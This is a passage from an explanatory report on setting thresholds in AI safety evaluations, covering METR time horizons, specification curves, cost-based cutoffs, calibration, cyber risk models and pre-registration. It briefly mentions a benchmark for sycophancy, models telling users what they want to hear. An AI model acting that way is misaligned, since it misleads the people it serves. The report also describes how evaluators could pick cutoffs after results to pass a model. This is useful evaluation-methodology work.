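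Pass/fail verdicts are less stable. Suppose a buyer rejected any model that was risky in more than half of the scenarios. Seven of the 11 models would pass with the cutoff at 0.3, but only five would pass if any warning sign counted. The two models whose verdicts changed, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking, have rates of about 47 and 59 percent.

Kumarage and colleagues also use a cutoff that excludes nothing. They call a sign "critical" if its weight is 0.7 or more, and 0.7 is the lowest weight in their scheme. Each of the 11 models showed at least one critical sign exactly as often as it showed any sign. They take this as evidence that the scenarios elicit substantive misbehavior, but the two rates would match however the models behaved.

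### Time horizons at different success rates

For a test of ability, evaluators can plot success against difficulty. METR does this with software tasks, measuring difficulty by how long a human expert takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defined a model's 50 percent *time horizon* as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster than a person.

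METR fits a curve for each model:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Two invented models show how much the choice of p matters.

| Success rate | Horizon if h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 | Horizon if h = 8 hours and β = 1 |
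|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |

One model can have a longer time horizon than another at 50 percent success but a shorter one at 80 percent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares METR's results and gives Grok 4 a 50 percent horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But at 80 percent, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record of 20 minutes until GPT-5 reached 25.

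The choice of success rate can also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50 percent, but on it or slightly below it at 80 percent. The choice can also affect whether a model passes a capability threshold. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent would put it past Anthropic's former checkpoint of two to eight hours, but its horizon of a little over one hour at 80 percent would fall short.

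METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. This limitation is important for safety because an attacker who can retry may need only a low success rate, while a model that runs a long operation without help may need a very high one. METR also points out that a 50 percent horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

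Published time horizons are imprecise even at a 50 percent success rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) cited 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is about 12 times the lower one, and an evaluator couldn't show whether the model was above or below any cutoff in that range.

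The intervals are so wide because the test is nearly saturated and has few long tasks. When METR expanded its tests in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest (METR, 2026). In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had expected Mythos to reach about 40 hours at 50 percent and 6 hours at 80 percent, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours. The 80 percent horizon was therefore more useful for Mythos, because it was still within the range of the tasks.

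METR has since updated its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new set includes much longer tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would cross a cutoff set at twice the current horizon before spring. Faisal adds that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

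A curve covers only the kind of task tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. But the gap is still far larger than the difference between horizons at most cutoffs anyone would consider.

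### Every defensible analysis

Analysts make many choices before they have a curve. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed *specification-curve analysis* to show how much such choices affect the results. The analyst lists every defensible option at each step, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots all the results from lowest to highest. A panel underneath marks which options produced each result. Three ways to fit a curve, two sets of tasks and two ways to treat doubtful task lengths would give 12 results. If all 12 are on the same side of a cutoff, the verdict doesn't depend on those choices. If they are split, the panel shows which choice splits them.

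METR (2026) came close to reporting results at every cutoff in March, when it recalculated its time horizons under many alternatives. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later examined the human completion times in more detail.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes) |
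| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for random errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% shorter for the best models |
| Failed human attempts included | 28 to 47% longer |

Most of METR's alternatives shortened the 50 percent horizon, but many of them lengthened the 80 percent one. Both effects arise partly because the standard curve flattens to fit models' occasional failures on very easy tasks. In one test, METR counted every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Under a cutoff based on the 50 percent horizon alone, a model could therefore be judged less dangerous because it had become more reliable.

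METR found that reasonable choices generally kept the estimates inside its confidence intervals, and it considered the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty. But it mostly varied one choice at a time, and a specification curve would also show the combinations. If the effects multiplied, using only private tasks together with the least favorable curve would reduce a 12-hour estimate to 4.7 hours. Including failed human attempts instead could raise it to between 15 and 18 hours. With a cutoff of eight hours, the verdict would therefore depend on which choices the analyst made.

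Rates of progress are more robust. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could lengthen or shorten the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. The estimates of Anthropic's speedup were less stable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of them with several other trend lines, one of which implied a speedup of 1.63 after a one-time jump.

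Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A cutoff between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor choice because a small gain in ability could move a model from well below it to well above it.

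A specification curve depends on someone's judgment about which analyses are defensible. Adding many similar versions of a favorable analysis would make the favorable result look typical. The analyses are also not independent, and some are better than others, so the share of results above a cutoff is not the probability that the true value is above it. METR partly addressed this by checking how well each fitted curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A simple version that gave every model the same slope predicted best, which is a reason to give it more weight than the others.

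### The decision that remains

Publishing a curve postpones the choice of a cutoff, which someone still has to make, but many cases don't require agreement on the exact number. Suppose a buyer will accept a model that is risky in at most 30 percent of scenarios. In the study by Kumarage and colleagues, glm-5 passes whether the buyer counts any warning sign or only scores above 0.3, and nine other models fail either way. Only MiniMax-M2.5 depends on the choice, failing at 37 percent under the first rule and passing at 24 percent under the second. The buyer can look closely at that one model without settling on a cutoff for all of them.

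A published curve also lets outsiders see how close a decision was, and apply a different cutoff if their circumstances differ from the developer's. The curve needs error bars for these uses, particularly at the ends, where there are few cases. An evaluator with 500 harmless examples can draw the curve down to a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, but has no data to support it there.

The more serious risk is that a company with a full curve can choose which correct figure to give each audience. It could tell customers that its model has a 12-hour horizon and tell regulators that the horizon is about one hour, with each figure correct at a different success rate. Kumarage and colleagues advise people making high-stakes decisions to look at several cutoffs instead of relying on one. Developers can report results that way, but their safety frameworks still have to specify the point on the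 curve at which they must act.

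## Deriving the cutoff from probabilities and costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose the cutoff. A developer who knows the probability that a case is dangerous and the cost of each kind of error can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability of danger, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting, for example by blocking a request, costs C_FP if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing costs C_FN if the case is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

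p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

| A miss costs | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| as much as a false alarm | 50% |
| 1.5 times as much | 40% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 9,999 times as much | 0.01% |

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. For the ten invented requests, a cutoff of 0.40 is right if a miss costs 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the cutoff falls to 0.01, and the classifier should block all ten requests because the lowest score is 0.05. Net benefit uses the same relationship to weigh false alarms against correct blocks.

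The formula assumes that correct verdicts cause no losses and that acting removes the danger completely. If a safeguard prevents only half of the harm, the 1 percent cutoff rises to about 2 percent. A developer may then do better to look for a stronger safeguard than to use the weak one less often.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

The rule works only with calibrated scores. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and a filter gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.5 percent when 2 percent of them are dangerous. The rule sets the cutoff at 1 percent, so the filter allows them all and misses 20 dangerous requests, which costs as much as 1,980 false alarms. Blocking them all would have caused only 980 false alarms.

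A *reliability diagram* shows such errors. An analyst groups cases with similar scores and plots the share of each group that was dangerous (vertical axis) against the group's average score (horizontal axis). If the scores are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores overstate the danger, as they do in both halves of the ten invented requests.

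Low cutoffs are the hardest to check. If 10 of 1,000 requests with scores near 1 percent are dangerous, the observed rate matches the scores, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. At scores near 0.01 percent, an analyst would need about 100,000 requests for the same relative precision.

The *Brier score* summarizes the quality of a set of probabilities in one number. An analyst subtracts each case's outcome (1 if dangerous, 0 if harmless) from its probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all cases. A lower score is better. The probabilities for the ten invented requests have a Brier score of 0.153. Halving them all raises the score to 0.193. Giving every request the base rate of 40 percent would result in 0.24.

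The Brier score is much less helpful when danger is rare. Suppose 10 of a million requests are dangerous. A useless filter that gives every request a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.00001. An excellent filter that gives 20 requests, including all 10 dangerous ones, a probability of 50 percent and the rest zero has a score of 0.000005. Both scores look almost perfect. A logarithmic score, which uses the same −ln p as pretraining loss, separates the two filters because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning a dangerous request a probability of zero.

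Analysts can often correct poorly calibrated scores without retraining the classifier. *Platt scaling* converts each score to a logit z, replaces z with a + b × z, and converts the result back to a probability. The analyst chooses a and b to fit cases with known outcomes. *Isotonic regression* allows any adjustment that never reverses the order of two cases. On the ten invented requests, it would change the scores of A and B to 100 percent, those of C through F to 50 percent, and those of G through J to zero.

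Those zeros show the danger of recalibrating on too little data. Four harmless requests are compatible with a true rate of harmful requests of up to 53 percent, but the corrected scores would let all similar requests through at any cutoff. Analysts therefore need many cases for recalibration and separate cases to test the result.

### From a risk tolerance to a number of clean trials

A similar calculation can show how many safety tests a model should pass before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses: an unsafe model gives harmful output at some rate u, and an acceptable one does so half as often. The calculation has four steps:

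1. Choose L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release is justified when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L.
2. State the prior odds, O, that the model is unsafe.
3. Calculate how much a clean result changes those odds. After n independent trials with no harmful output, they are O × ((1 − u)/(1 − u/2))ⁿ.
4. Find the smallest n that brings the odds down to 1/L.

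With L = 100 and even prior odds, a developer can release the model once the probability that it is unsafe falls below about 1 percent. The middle column shows the number of clean trials needed. The last column shows the number from a simpler formula, (1 − u)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which only requires that an unsafe model would pass at most 1 percent of the time.

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed | Simpler formula |
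|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The larger figures are correct for the hypotheses in the paper. The simpler formula gives about half as many trials because it effectively compares the unsafe model with one that never does harm. An acceptable model that sometimes does harm is also unlikely to produce a long run without any, so such a run is weaker evidence in its favor. The number of trials needed therefore depends heavily on how "acceptable" is defined. For an unsafe rate of 1 percent, it is 509 if an acceptable model does harm a tenth as often, and 4,562 if it does harm nine tenths as often.

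The number of clean trials required also depends on the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A developer who starts with a 10 percent probability needs 478, while one who starts at 90 percent needs 1,351. A confident company could therefore justify a test about a third as long as a skeptical regulator would want, even if they agreed about the costs.

If a test allows no harmful outputs in 915 trials, an acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent would pass only about 1 percent of the time. A longer test that tolerates some harmful outputs works much better. Each harmful output roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 more clean trials offset that increase. With 5,000 trials, a developer could accept up to 29 harmful outputs under the same standard of evidence, and an acceptable model would pass about 82 percent of the time.

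All these figures assume independent trials. If a test uses groups of 25 similar prompts with results correlated at 0.1, it needs about 3.4 times as many prompts, or roughly 3,100 instead of 915. The largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100. Existing tests can therefore support a release decision when the worrying harm rate is around 1 percent, but not when it is 0.1 percent or lower.

A test by more skilled attackers can need far fewer trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of attackers would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, so three independent failures are enough for L = 100. To estimate the real rates, a developer would have to try the same attack on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable, and few developers publish such results.

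### Expected harm

So far, we have treated every miss as equally harmful. But misuse of a model could cause anything from a small fraud to a disaster. The usual way to combine these outcomes is to multiply the probability of each by its severity and add the results.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds use the same units for different dangers, so a company can avoid accidentally being strict about one and lax about another. But risk estimates are much less reliable than capability tests. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely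 mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

That requires a model of how an ability leads to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
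3. Estimate these quantities for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, usually benchmarks, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if a model could solve tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

Modest increases can multiply into a large one. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to $144 million a year, almost three times as much.

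In the fifth step, experts consider about five levels of ability for each quantity. They give a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, discuss the answers as a group, and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the danger in question. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had language models answer in place of experts. The models' answers closely followed the trends in the answers of one of two human groups.

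To check their human reviewers, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one specialist could spot planted errors. The other nine figures could still be wrong in ways nobody would notice.

The method probably understates the harm from rare disasters. If one attack in a thousand costs $10 billion and the rest cost $1 million each, the average cost is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack would answer $1 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such extremes separately. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favors attacks that have happened before.

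*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, counts this work among the field's few foundational publications. The first large application is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which covers nine attack scenarios. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list of scenarios, but only one expert reviewed each set of baseline figures.

### Bayesian networks

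Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer when stages share a cause. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each of two stages and the stages are independent, the chance of completing both is 25 percent. If success at both depends entirely on the attacker's skill, the chance of completing both is 50 percent. A *Bayesian network* can represent such links in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain quantity, each arrow shows that one quantity influences another, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

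Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend these networks as an alternative to cutoffs that divide models into risky and safe. They illustrate the approach with phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to get passwords or money.

An invented example shows how new evidence changes a network's estimates. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model can write expert-level phishing emails. Expert-level emails fool 30 percent of recipients and ordinary ones fool 10 percent, so the expected success rate of the model's emails is 14 percent. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of expert-level models pass, but only 10 percent of others. The chance that it is expert-level rises to 69 percent, and the expected success rate rises to 24 percent.

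As real data arrive, they can also outweigh the expert estimates in a network. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of past cases. An estimate of 30 percent with a weight of 20 cases counts as 6 successes in 20. If investigators later record 5 successes in 80 real cases, the combined estimate is 11 in 100, or 11 percent.

The result is a probability, so a developer still needs a cutoff to act on it. The network's advantage is that a reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can find the node that led to it, change that node and see whether the verdict changes.

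### A cyber model with a one-billion-dollar reference

Anterola and colleagues applied the expected-harm approach to cyberattacks in more detail than anyone had for biology. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten types of attack, from password theft by unskilled criminals to national sabotage, and chose values for how many extra attacks AI would enable and how often those would succeed.

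For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 percent more with it. If 60 percent of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion. The 60 percent comes from Claude Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

Across all ten types, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through the developer's service. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a reference of $1 billion, which they take from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To keep the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release gives them.

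| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
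| The developer's staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The conclusion about public access is the most robust. It holds at every baseline in the table, and it still holds after allowing for better defenses, which the main calculation ignores. About 73 percent of the headline figure comes from high-volume crimes by less skilled attackers, such as phishing. If AI-assisted defenders canceled out all of that, $18.25 billion would remain.

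The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker. It depends on guesses about how well a company can screen out each kind of attacker, for which the paper cites no evidence. At the highest baseline, the total would exceed $1 billion if screening let through 1.6 times as much harm as assumed. The paper rightly calls its screening figures targets for an audit, not findings about existing safeguards.

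Even the conclusion about public access can fail if several inputs change together. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate of skilled attacks on companies by multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, and got 8.4 percent instead of 60 percent. The added harm would fall to about $0.55 billion with that figure, a baseline of $100 billion, and the assumption that defenders cancel out the high-volume crimes. This combination is unfavorable to their case but not absurd, especially since The Last Ones simulates a weakly defended network.

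The $1 billion reference is also a poor match for the calculation. In SB 53 it refers to damage from a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, an increase of just 0.2 percent adds $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough guide to scale.

The calculation gives little guidance on where to set a capability threshold, because even a model that never completed The Last Ones would add $49.9 billion a year under the same assumptions, almost 50 times the reference. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed minimum threshold by the first completed attacks, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to release an AI system and for showing which safeguards most need independent measurement.

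### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues could not repeat the exercise for biological weapons because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Nobody has observed how often people attempt such attacks, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Researchers studying cybercrime can compare their assumptions with breach reports, surveys of victims and simulated attacks.

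The difficulty is greater because an attack has several stages, and AI currently helps most with those that depend on information. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing the information stages and a 1 percent chance of completing the physical ones, which gives an overall chance of 0.8 percent. Guaranteeing success at the information stages would raise the overall chance only to 1 percent, while doubling the chance at the physical stages would raise it to 1.6 percent. Most existing tests measure help with the information stages. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a whole attack, still distinguishes between the best models, and has been validated by several organizations.

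Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering a whole attack. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. But the trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the true ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 could be above or below 2.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. AI would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling, and the increase came mainly from the hardest stages. In effect, a 10 percent chance of a doubling would be enough. Under the cost rule, that cutoff is right only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false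 alarm, and that ratio seems far too low for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

### Events that have not happened

The lack of attacks also makes it impossible to check calibration directly. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year, but it could be 1 percent. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99 percent at the lower rate and 90 percent at the higher one. Ten quiet years would therefore barely help to decide between the two estimates, and AI systems would have changed greatly in the meantime.

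Analysts can still test parts of the estimate. They can compare forecasts of common frauds or failed attacks with what happens, and see whether the forecasters are usually too confident. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly losses do not change, someone should review its assumptions. These checks can expose a bad model, but an expert who predicts phishing well may still be wrong about a pandemic.

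In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies should publish numbers even if they are guesses. They examined the frameworks of five AI companies, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or provided for estimating probabilities. They also want companies to estimate the risk from threats nobody has identified, which a list of scenarios leaves out. They think adding up the risks honestly would show that continued development is too dangerous.

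Readers can accept their case for publishing estimates without sharing that conclusion. A company that releases a model has already judged the risk acceptable, and publishing a number lets other people see and dispute that judgment. But people may trust a guess too much once it appears in a formula. Koessler and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, in which risk estimates inform decisions but do not determine them alone until they become more reliable. For instance, a high estimate could trigger more tests or a report to the board.

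### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how much harm is too much. The ratio of costs in the basic rule contains that decision, because it compares deaths or damage with the benefits people lose when a company delays a model or blocks a request.

Companies have a reason to choose a different ratio from the public's because they don't bear all the costs of an accident. Suppose a delay costs $10 million and an accident would do $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $100 million. A company that counted only its own losses would delay a release if the probability of an accident exceeded 9 percent, but it should delay at 0.1 percent if it counts everyone's losses. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limit.

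Other industries have set limits on risk, but they don't agree on a number. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. That comparison would be especially hard for AI, because its benefits include scientific discoveries whose value may never appear in a company's revenue.

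Some regulators use two cutoffs instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar rule for AI would make a small error in an estimate less decisive, but it would require justifying a second cutoff.

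A legal limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one can easily adjust the total to fit the limit. Regulators might still have to make their own estimates, and they would need information about the models that only the companies have.

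## Fixing the rule before the result

A company that picks its cutoff after seeing a model's score can nearly always find a defensible one that the model passes. *Pre-registration* prevents this by requiring the evaluator to publish a dated plan with the test, the analysis and the cutoff before anyone knows the result.

### What the plan has to contain

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom an evaluator has without a plan fixed in advance. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

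Some economists have argued that pre-registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this ease is the problem, because a researcher can keep trying combinations until one gives the desired result. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since it reveals only the combination the researcher kept. Vaccaro's argument is especially strong for safety tests, because outsiders usually can't rerun a test on an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

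A plan for a safety test needs at least seven entries. Each missing one leaves the evaluator a way to change the verdict.

| Entry | What the evaluator can still do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Test a weaker version, or leave a filter on |
| Test items | Drop tasks as "broken" after the model solves them |
| Elicitation budget | Stop before the model succeeds, or continue until it does |
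| Exclusions | Count crashes and refusals as failures, or ignore them |
| Analysis | Pick the statistic that gives the preferred answer |
| Cutoff | Move the line to the other side of the score |
| Action | Accept the verdict but decide that it requires nothing |

An evaluator can still experiment first and register whichever setup gave the most convenient result. Suppose a model completes an attack 20 percent of the time. If the evaluator tries three equally good sets of prompts, ten times each, the chance that at least one set produces no completed attacks is 29 percent, compared with 11 percent for a single set. Vaccaro therefore wants the plan to disclose which models and how many prompts the researcher tried beforehand. Researchers can lie about this, but colleagues and auditors can check the record.

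*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, also has evaluators state which deviations from the plan they will allow and what result they expect. Stating the expected result makes it harder to claim afterwards that a surprising score had been expected.

Developers could train their models on published safety test questions, a problem that most psychology experiments don't have. An evaluator can keep the questions secret by depositing them with a third party or publishing only a *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file.

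### A filled-in plan for a cyber test

This invented plan is for a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network.

| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Model | The release candidate of May 1, with its cyber filters off |
| Test items | One network of 20 steps, which only the evaluator has seen |
| Elicitation budget | 30 separate attempts of 100 million tokens each, with the same tools and no hints |
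| Exclusions | Repeat an attempt if the evaluator's servers fail or the model looks up the solution; count refusals as failures, but declare the test invalid if there are more than three |
| Analysis | Count the attempts that reach step 20 |
| Cutoff | Three completions |
| Action | At three or more, release only to vetted customers; below three, release with the usual filters and test again within three months |

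The evaluator can calculate the error rates before testing starts. A model whose true rate of completing the attack is 20 percent would reach the cutoff in 96 percent of such tests. At a true rate of 5 percent, it would do so in 19 percent of tests, and at 2 percent, in 2 percent. If the developer considers a 5 percent rate dangerous, it should lower the cutoff or plan more attempts before it knows whom the change will favor.

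Suppose the model completes two attempts, and the evaluator's server fails at step 19 of a third. The plan requires the interrupted attempt to be repeated, which could bring the number of completed attempts to three. Without a rule on exclusions, the developer could instead count the interrupted attempt as a failure and release the model to everyone.

Researchers can also plan in advance for different results. Vaccaro's template allows them to switch to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90 percent, provided they wrote down that rule first. A cyber evaluator could commit in advance to checking the tools if no attempt gets past step 5. Researchers can still report discoveries they did not plan for, as long as they label them exploratory.

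### Heart trials and psychology experiments

Medicine has the longest experience with registration. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8 percent).

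The researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but registration and the date coincide completely in these data, so their effects can't be separated. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. They found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about equally often in both periods, so a change in the use of placebos doesn't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved by the later period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the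 trials.

Psychologists have studied a stricter system, the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews a study and decides whether to publish it before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Part of the gap probably exists because journals can reject an ordinary paper for a disappointing result, but not a registered report. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

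Registration without that advance review may do much less. Psychologists compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among the registered ones. But the registered studies typically had larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated the sample size they needed. So the planning itself seems to help, but the evidence that registration stops people from adjusting their analysis is weaker than Vaccaro's summary suggests.

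Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, while AI developers hope to find no danger. If developers have been choosing tests and cutoffs that favor the result they want, registration should lead to more "dangerous" verdicts.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration, which means fixing the analysis rules before seeing the results, "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Gringras registered a study of whether scaffolding changes six models' scores on safety benchmarks, and stated in advance that an average difference within 2 percentage points would count as equivalence. Two kinds of scaffolding lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which is within that margin but was statistically significant because the study had 60,112 scored answers. Without the registered margin, a researcher could have presented the same difference as either a proven harm or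 no meaningful change.

The study also shows that a registered plan can specify the wrong test. Gringras had registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but then realized that they tested factual recall. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a comparison. Readers can see both the mistake and the correction, though registration can do little more than that when a plan is bad.

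Companies' reports often omit even the basic figures that a plan would require. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public documents about leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

### Frameworks that change

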